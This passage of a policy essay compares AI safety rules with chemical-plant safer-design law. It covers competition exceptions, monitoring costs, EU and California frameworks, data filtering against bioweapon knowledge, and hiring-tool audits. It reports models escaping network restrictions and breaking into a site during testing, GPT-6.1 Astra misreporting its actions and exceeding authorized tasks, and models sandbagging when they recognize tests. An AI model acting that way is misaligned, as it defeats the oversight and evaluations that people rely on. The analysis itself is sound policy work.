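However, the article does not specify who judges what is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected most providers to certify themselves and warned that commercial providers have an incentive to settle doubtful questions in favor of lower costs. As a compromise, they suggested Britain's ALARP standard, which requires reducing a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Some practitioners require more spending relative to the benefit as the risk grows, which would suit rare but catastrophic AI failures.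 ALARP would make the weighing of costs more open only if providers had to show their figures to someone who could reject them.

### Competition as a reason to do less

Refineries compete too, but the chemical rules define feasibility without mentioning what competitors do. Two leading AI developers, by contrast, mention competition in their policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, then announce the change, judge that the change does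 not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The provision drew criticism when it appeared. Fortune (2025) quoted the sentence "we may adjust our requirements," which sounds looser than the conditions OpenAI listed right after it.

The exception rests on a serious argument that a refinery could not make. A refinery's conversion protects its own neighbors completely even if another refinery keeps its HF. But if one developer releases a model that helps people make weapons, a second developer prevents less harm by refusing the same help, because a would-be attacker can use the first model. Refusing may also cost the second developer more, since customers who prefer fewer refusals can switch to its rival.

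The argument works only for misuse, not for harm a model causes by itself. In July 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape. A law that accepted competition as an excuse could limit that excuse to misuse, but OpenAI's provision has no such limit.

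The conditions also allow safeguards to weaken across all developers. Suppose three developers with equal numbers of users each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and one then drops to 50 percent. The other two could drop to 60 percent and still be more protective than the first. The share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 5 percent to 43 percent. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge its own contribution to that risk, which may look small compared with what the first developer has already done.

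OpenAI also makes that judgment itself, and no outsider has to agree. A group of its senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a broader exception to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for this exception is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

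As a legal rule, though, the exception would largely cancel the duty. If two developers are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause. The exception would apply most often in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to hurry. A regulator would also have to measure the lead, and much of the evidence would be in unreleased models.

These are company policies, and no law requires regulators to accept the exceptions. But policies can become the basis of legal compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices align with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code for general-purpose models, with its own framework remaining the foundation. If a law required a developer only to follow its own policy, the developer would both write and apply the feasibility clause.

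A company could also rewrite the clause. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was replacing much of its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new monitoring it announced at the same time was stricter than before, so companies do not always loosen their rules when they rewrite them, though one under more financial pressure might.

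OpenAI's leaders have proposed a better answer to competition: shared safety standards, so that developers who take more precautions don't fall behind, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company said that pausing its training had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Under a common rule, a rival's unsafe release would be a violation rather than an excuse for other developers to take fewer precautions. The rule would not bind developers in countries that rejected it, and OpenAI left open how to enforce the standards.

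### What safer models cost

OpenAI has published how much computation one of its safeguards adds. The new monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. Constantin reports that this adds about 20 percent to the computation. OpenAI now requires the monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Since August 7, it has also monitored all uses of its Astra model that involve tools.

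If monitoring adds 20 percent, a 100-day training run would take 120 days on the same machines, and a $500 million run would cost another $100 million. A developer with a smaller run would pay less, because the added cost is proportional to the cost of the run. A small refinery that replaces its HF unit gets no comparable discount. Now that OpenAI accepts the extra 20 percent, another developer of similar models would also struggle to show that monitoring was infeasible.

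Anthropic measured a similar cost in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It tested programs that screen a model's conversations for attempts to get dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The programs added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of users' requests.

Both figures are for add-on safeguards, since the monitored model can still do everything it could before. They don't help estimate the cost of a model without the dangerous ability, just as EPA's average cost for detectors and barriers didn't help estimate the cost of replacing HF.

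Companies also bear costs beyond detection. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. A company that compares only the price of safeguards with its present costs leaves out the cost of interruptions like the 11-day halt.

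Lost performance is harder to put in dollars than extra computation. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unsafe or unauthorized. Suppose a cautious version of a model finishes only 90 of 100 tasks without help because it stops to ask permission, while a bolder version finishes 95. The cautious version completes about 5 percent fewer tasks but leaves twice as many unfinished. Both comparisons are accurate, but a company that wanted to call the cautious version infeasible would cite the unfinished tasks.

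The cost of delay depends just as much on assumptions. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, the estimated cost of holding it back for 50 days would be $500 million in lost sales. The actual loss would be smaller if customers waited and larger if some moved to a rival for good. The company would know more than a regulator about which was likely, but it could not be sure.

The benefit estimate is a bigger problem than the cost estimate. Suppose the $100 million of monitoring cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The expected benefit is $200 million, so the monitoring is worth buying. If the developer estimates a cut of only 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit falls to $20 million, a fifth of the cost. The developer could then reject the monitoring under an ALARP test that required spending up to three times the benefit, but not under one that required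 up to ten times. Chemical companies can base such estimates on decades of accidents, but AI developers have only a short record of incidents, and none of those described here came near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has sometimes accepted the cost of delay. On September 28, 2026, it said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

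OpenAI scrapped the release during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls a heated battle with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. No regulator ordered OpenAI to do so. It could have pointed out that the model was better in some ways, including at persevering with difficult tasks, and released it with a warning. Developers with competitors therefore do not always find caution infeasible.

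The delay lasted less than seven weeks. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If so, OpenAI kept its technical position despite losing time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases."

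It was also a relatively easy case. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and could keep selling it. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so the fault that made the model less safe also made it a worse product. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of security incidents. A harder test would be a model that pleased its users while endangering other people, like a refinery that is profitable for its owner and risky for the town.

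OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra was closer to that test. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI rated the model Critical for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. It had paused some work on the model in August. It then released the model with stronger safeguards, including restrictions on who could use its full cybersecurity abilities. That may have been the right choice, because the same abilities help defenders repair their systems. But it resembles what most New Jersey plants did when they kept the hazard and improved the protection around it.

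According to InfoCom, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Both companies have shown that they can tolerate delays of weeks, but neither example shows that a developer would permanently give up a profitable ability.

### Changing a model and changing a refinery

A refinery may need years and hundreds of millions of dollars to replace its HF unit. An AI developer can add a new monitor to a finished model without rebuilding it, and can withdraw a model from its own servers in a day. Changing what a model has learned is harder, because the developer must train the model further and repeat its tests. Developers still have less reason than refineries to argue that an existing design is too expensive to change.

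AI developers also replace their products much faster than chemical companies replace their processes. EPA wants to require the study of safer options only for new chemical processes, which would exempt existing units for decades. The same limit would matter less in AI because a developer may release several models in a year, so a rule covering only new models would soon cover most of what the leading companies sell. It would still miss older models inside other companies' products and models that people have already downloaded, which the developer cannot recall.

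A finding of infeasibility would go out of date just as fast. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. By mid-August, the same monitoring was required for its most capable training runs. New Jersey's plants review their options every five years, but a developer's reason for rejecting a safeguard in June might no longer hold by September.

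Because AI developers release new models quickly, they also have a fair complaint against slow regulators. A six-week review would be a minor delay in a three-year refinery conversion, but it could take up most of the time between two AI releases and cost the developer more than the safeguard under review. A rule modeled on Contra Costa's, with written findings and appeals to elected officials, could make even a cheap safeguard expensive.

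Regulators could avoid much of this delay by asking for the study before training starts, when the developer is still choosing its design and has not yet spent the money. They could then examine the developer's reasons while the model trains. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, so an outside decision would fit at those points in its schedule. Its own staff and board currently conduct those reviews.

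## Is there a fixed standard for a "safer" AI system?

A developer required to study safer options before training a model would need a baseline for comparison, and current AI policy offers two kinds. The EU's code for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) lets a developer compare a new model with one that counts as safe. Many companies instead use their own policies to assess marginal risk, the harm a model adds compared with what is already available.

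### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The first comparison comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed.

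The developer first chooses a "safe reference model." The developer must know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the Code assumes this is true if the developer built the model itself. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have either gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or reached the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025.

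The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, under three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks, or standard tests, are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
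- The developer knows of no difference between the models that it would expect to cause "a material increase in the systemic risk," and it has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before or after release, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every danger the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated reports that companies otherwise send the AI Office every six months on their most capable models. It must still do its own assessment of the model and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

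This makes sense for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three related models at once. If the company has shown that the largest is safe and gives a smaller one similar safeguards, a second round of outside testing would probably find little.

The provision also names a danger, a comparator and a measure, which are much of what a claim of inherent safety needs. But the comparator may never have had a full assessment, since a model can qualify if it was on the market before July 10, 2025 and nobody has reason to think it too dangerous.

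Published copies of the Code also differ on the benchmarks. The web copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for tests of both general ability and ability related to the danger in question, while the copy dated July 10 refers only to "relevant" tests. The difference matters because a model can be weaker than its reference model overall but better at virology.

The margin of error leaves some room for drift. On a test of 900 questions, two equally able models can easily score 4 percentage points apart by chance. If a developer treats 4 points as negligible and compares each new model with the previous one, the score could rise by 20 points over five releases without any model failing the comparison. The Code does not expressly forbid this, provided that each model completes its own assessment, but it tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for measurement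 errors, which should limit the drift if they follow it.

Another comparator in the Code changes without any decision by the developer. A company need not meet the Code's security requirements, which guard against theft, for a model less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But each stronger open release exempts more models from these requirements, whether or not the open model was safe to release.

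### Marginal risk with a moving comparator

Marginal risk is always measured against a baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises lawmakers to ask whether AI models create risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines, a baseline that stays roughly fixed. A company can instead compare its model with the most dangerous one already available, but that baseline rises whenever a more dangerous model is released.

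*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who attempt a dangerous laboratory task succeed using only textbooks and search engines. A rule allows developers to release a model if it raises the success rate by no more than a fifth above the rate with the best model already available. Every developer obeys the rule, and each new model raises the rate by the full fifth.

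| Release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 20% (over no AI) | 20% |
| Second | 14 | 20% | 44% |
| Fourth | 21 | 20% | 107% |
| Eighth | 43 | 20% | 330% |
| Twelfth | 89 | 20% | 792% |

All twelve models pass the same test. With four such releases a year across the industry, the success rate would rise almost ninefold in three years. Each model also adds more successes than the last, from 2 per 1,000 attempts for the first to 15 for the twelfth. A rule that compared every model's success rate with the rate without AI, and allowed it to double at most, would have stopped the fourth model.

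*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. GovAI describes a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases add up without anyone noticing.

The marginal calculation is still correct about the benefit of blocking the twelfth model. A ban would prevent 15 successes per 1,000 attempts, not 79, because anyone turned away could use the eleventh.

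However, this holds only while the eleventh model remains available. Its developer could lower the baseline again by withdrawing it, unless the weights were already public. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

The comparison also fails for accidents. GovAI notes that harms such as bad health advice tend to grow with the number of users, so a second careless chatbot harms more people even if the first was just as careless. A company may also misjudge its competitor, because it cannot easily measure the competitor's model or the strength of its safeguards.

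A baseline without AI has drawbacks too. A rule based on it could block a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have, and the baseline will become harder to reproduce as search engines and textbooks incorporate AI. A regulator could ask for both figures, using the increase over the latest model to estimate what blocking this release would achieve and the increase over the fixed baseline to judge whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. In the invented sequence, the second figure would have alerted the regulator at the fourth release, when a rule for all developers could still have stopped most of the growth.

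### Three ways to limit help with biological weapons

A developer that wants to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons can filter dangerous material out of the training data. It can instead train the model normally and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge, or leave the knowledge in place and screen users' requests and the model's answers.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the first two in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version discarded all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents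 that were only about ordinary biology. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

To test removal, the researchers used circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. They measured the results with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

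Both methods worked on unaltered models. Filtering did slightly better when the models had to judge each answer separately, with scores close to chance, and circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Neither changed general ability more than slightly.

They differed much more after further training. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on text related to the danger, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtered models resisted this far better than models with earlier safeguards, which other researchers had typically undone in a few hundred steps or fewer. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

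Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when testers gave the model a passage containing the information. Filtered models could use the passage to answer questions, while models with circuit breaking mostly could not. Combining both methods gave the best protection overall, but no model resisted testers who both retrained it and supplied the information.

As a fourth approach, the researchers taught the models false information about the subject. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that the false documents had still taught the models enough about biology to guess better on tests.

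These are good experiments on small models. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, and did not try to match the best models of that size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

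### Which of the three is inherently safer?

Filtering is the closest of the three to removing HF from a refinery, because the dangerous knowledge never enters the model. Screening is an add-on safeguard. Circuit breaking may only suppress the knowledge it appears to remove, since a little retraining can bring it back.

The ranking depends on who controls the model and what it can reach.

| Situation | Filtering | Removal after training | Screening |
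|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are public | Resists extensive retraining | Ordinary retraining can undo it | Anyone running their own copy can leave it out |
| Model can look things up | Gives little protection if the information is easy to find | Helps unless someone retrains the model | Can still work on the developer's servers |
| Legitimate biologists need help | Removes the knowledge for everyone | Removes the knowledge for everyone | Can exempt approved users |

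For an open-weight model, filtering is the inherently safer choice because it is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on users leaving the downloaded model unchanged. The advantage is smaller when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because outsiders can't freely retrain it or turn off the screening.

A search tool weakens the protection gained by filtering a model's training data. A filtered model with internet access is like a plant that stores none of a dangerous chemical but can have it delivered within the hour. The hazard is gone if the assessment covers only the model, but much of it remains if the assessment includes the search tool.

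O'Brien and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. This marginal-risk argument is convincing for a simple fact. It is less convincing for scattered technical papers that a beginner could find but not understand, because a capable model might explain and combine them.

It is harder to judge how much filtering harms legitimate biology. The Code asks developers to create methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful medical abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on high-school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of both that test and their general knowledge test because those subjects overlap too much with dangerous knowledge. Their finding that the models kept their general ability therefore doesn't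 show what a vaccine researcher would lose. The list of suspect words included "pathogen," so the stricter filter probably discarded a good deal of useful medical text.

A developer that screens users can help the vaccine researcher and refuse a stranger, if it can tell them apart. The researchers suggested similar screening for filtered models on a company's servers, so that only trusted users could connect a model to a library of sensitive documents. The model's ability to use the information it is given would then be an advantage.

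Filtering data costs little before training, but a developer with a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch. Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. A developer may be able to remove a few facts about viruses without removing the rest of biology, but the ability to break into computers probably draws on the same general programming skill that customers pay for.

Later work treats filtering as one layer of protection. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls for filtering to help keep a model below a dangerous level of ability. If the model reaches that level anyway, the template adds identity checks, screening and monitoring, and rules out publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model's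 safeguards fail, and that later retraining can further weaken those safeguards. A comparison on the day of release therefore cannot show how much harm an open-weight model will eventually do.

### Thresholds that developers set

Under a fixed threshold, a model is compared with a stated level of danger, so the standard does not move when other models on the market change. The "High" and "Critical" ratings in OpenAI's framework work this way, as do two of the levels in METR's template. METR's level for hacking is a 50 percent success rate on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Its level for biological and chemical weapons is guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.

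The second level is hard to measure directly, so METR ties it to three models: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each developer had added safeguards as a precaution because its model might have reached the developer's own version of this level. Any model that performs similarly on related benchmarks counts as having reached it, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This is still a comparison, but the three reference models stay the same when a competitor releases a new one. Of the approaches described here, it comes closest to a fixed standard that a developer could apply now.

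METR notes that the Code has each developer define these levels, called "risk tiers," rather than prescribing them. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The developer then decides which safeguards each tier requires and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Companies can therefore set very different thresholds. METR's template starts at more than 100 deaths, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025 and that new laws increasingly refer to them. A law that enforces a company's own threshold makes it harder for the company to ignore, but the company may still be able to change it as easily as before.

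The Code makes changes visible, at least to the regulator. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, explain every revision in a log, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The AI Office can then see whether a company has raised a threshold just before a new model would have crossed it.

Some revisions are necessary because a threshold can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that this threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed and might soon cover hundreds. They wanted the obligations to reach only about 5 to 15 companies.

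A system of fixed thresholds can also let in a standard that moves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates two decisions in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A company first asks whether a model's abilities could enable extreme harm, and then whether its safeguards make it safe enough to release. The Forum says that developers make the second decision using either a baseline fixed at some point in the past or marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Under marginal risk, a model could cross a fixed threshold and still be released because a competitor's model is no safer.

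### When a model can recognize a test

All these standards rely on test results, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The Code counts this as a form of deception and tells developers to minimize the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the problems on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it recognizes half of all the problems as test problems and solves only 20 percent of those. It would score 40 percent and pass if the limit were 50 percent.

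The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, objects to current company policies partly for this reason. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that in fields with mature methods of risk assessment, the system being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment. HF, for example, is equally toxic whether or not an inspector is present.

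A high score is better evidence than a low one, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, while a model that fails may lack the ability, hide it, or have had poor instructions. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by giving the model better tools or training it further to bring out hidden abilities, as the Code recommends. A score that stays low after a serious effort is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, though the developers may still have missed it.

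The "similarly safe or safer" provision is especially vulnerable to models that hide their abilities. A low score helps the developer avoid independent evaluation, so the outsiders most likely to notice the hidden abilities might not test the model. The provision excludes models with known differences that could increase the risk, but this helps only if the developer has found the difference.

Filtering has the advantage that a developer can show what it left out of the training data, and that record doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. Similarly, an inspector who finds a tank empty doesn't need to rely on the alarm beside it. But the record is useful only if the filter caught the dangerous material, so someone would still have to check samples of what remained.

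### Are AI models easier to compare than plants?

AI models are easier to compare than refineries in several ways. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a test result from London also holds in California if the tools and safeguards are the same. A refinery's danger depends on its equipment, the wind and how many people live nearby. An evaluator can also give a hundred models the same questions in the same format and repeat the test after every change, while nobody can run a hundred refineries under identical conditions.

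AI researchers can also run controlled experiments that chemical regulators cannot. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with the same design on the same amount of text and changed only what the text contained, so they could attribute the difference in what the models knew to the filter. New Jersey cannot make a similar comparison because it has no identical set of plants that never had to study safer options. The researchers released their models, so others can check the results or try different tests.

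But a score that can be compared across models still doesn't measure how dangerous they are. The standard test used in *Deep Ignorance* covers factual knowledge, while making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. A program that always picks the longest answer would score 46 percent on the test, only about four points below the unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance* therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A developer who skipped this step might mainly learn which of two models is better at guessing.

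A refinery can estimate how many people a release of hydrogen fluoride (HF) would reach, but no benchmark shows how many more people would die if a model's score rose by 10 points. Studies that give one group of people a model and another group only ordinary resources come closer to estimating harm, because they measure what the model adds. But they take longer than a benchmark, and their results are noisier because people vary more than copies of a model do.

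The same test also helps only if someone runs it on the relevant models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models. The framework also advises developers to test again after any material change in training, tools or method of release. Unlike a refinery that has replaced its HF, a filtered model can regain much of the missing information as soon as someone connects it to a search engine.

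## Could AI regulators test a company's study of safer options?

One AI rule, New York City's Local Law 144, already has a measured record. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

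An employer doesn't have to change anything in response to an audit. If its tool favors men, it can post the results and keep using the tool, much as a New Jersey plant can call a safer option feasible and still decline it. Unlike the plant, the employer audits only the tool it has and doesn't study alternatives. But the city, like a chemical regulator, must judge a technical document that a company paid for.

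The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool advances people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

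### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, in the autumn of 2023. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

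Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by November 2024. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores or ranks people, so some companies may not need an audit.

Wright and colleagues could not tell whether nearly every employer was breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit might use no automated tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover the one it used. They call this situation "null compliance." Because of it, they could count the employers that complied but could not tell how many were required to.

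### How employers left the law's scope

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers rent the same software. The first gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and two other factors 30 percent each. The law covers this employer because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives the score 45 percent and a manager's rating 55 percent. The law doesn't cover the second employer, although it relies on the score more heavily than the first does.

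Each employer makes this judgment itself, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone to challenge it. When they emailed employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but a rejected candidate cannot check how much weight the employer gave the software's score.

Chemical companies have less room for this. A refinery with more than 1,000 pounds of HF in a process is in the federal program, whatever the company thinks of its safeguards, and an inspector can check the amount by measuring the tank. New Jersey's plants could dismiss safer options but still had to file a report, while an employer in New York could avoid producing the document at all.

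Wright and colleagues suggest covering every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer uses it. This would close the gap, but it would also cover some tools that barely affect hiring.

Leaving the law's scope can also be a real change, if the employer does it by no longer using automated tools. One employer said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers ask whether they need the tools. But the law doesn't require figures on bias among human reviewers, so nobody can tell whether the people who replaced the software treat candidates more fairly.

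### Why an unfavorable audit may never appear

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. The audited tools may have been mostly fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

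An employer has a financial reason to do that. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city rarely checks. A published audit with a low ratio could help rejected candidates win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more than the fines.

The published ratios can also mislead because applicants often leave their race or sex blank. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. The true ratio would be 0.74 if all 40 were women and 0.98 if all were men. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

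Their search also showed that such records are hard to check later. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some companies replaced each year's audit with the next one at the same web address. A regulator who wanted to know whether a tool had become fairer would need copies that someone else happened to save.

### What the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises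 Improvements*.

The city also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the data, the methods, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results. The city might have cleared some of these after investigating, but the gap is large given that both groups read the same documents.

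All 32 companies had published an audit, which is how researchers and civil-rights advocates had found them. Employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them therefore escaped even this review by the city.

The city had an enforcement workbook and could have consulted its own technology office, but it used neither in these reviews. It told the Comptroller that resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second argument is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and misses most of them would see little evidence even if violations were widespread.

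The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including more use of technical experts and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it. A future AI law could avoid that dispute by stating explicitly that the regulator has this power.

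### What frontier developers must hand over

The laws for the most advanced models define more firmly which companies they cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These are measurable amounts, like the pounds of HF in a tank, so a company can't leave the law's scope by describing its model differently. However, the state can't measure a past training run without the company's records.

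A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It could apparently meet this last requirement by reporting that none did.

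The company sends other information only to California's Office of Emergency Services. This includes a summary of the risks from using its models internally, usually sent every three months. The office must keep these summaries secure but doesn't have to evaluate them. It must review reports of critical safety incidents, which are normally due within 15 days. It may share these reports with other parts of government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but they are exempt from the state's public-records law.

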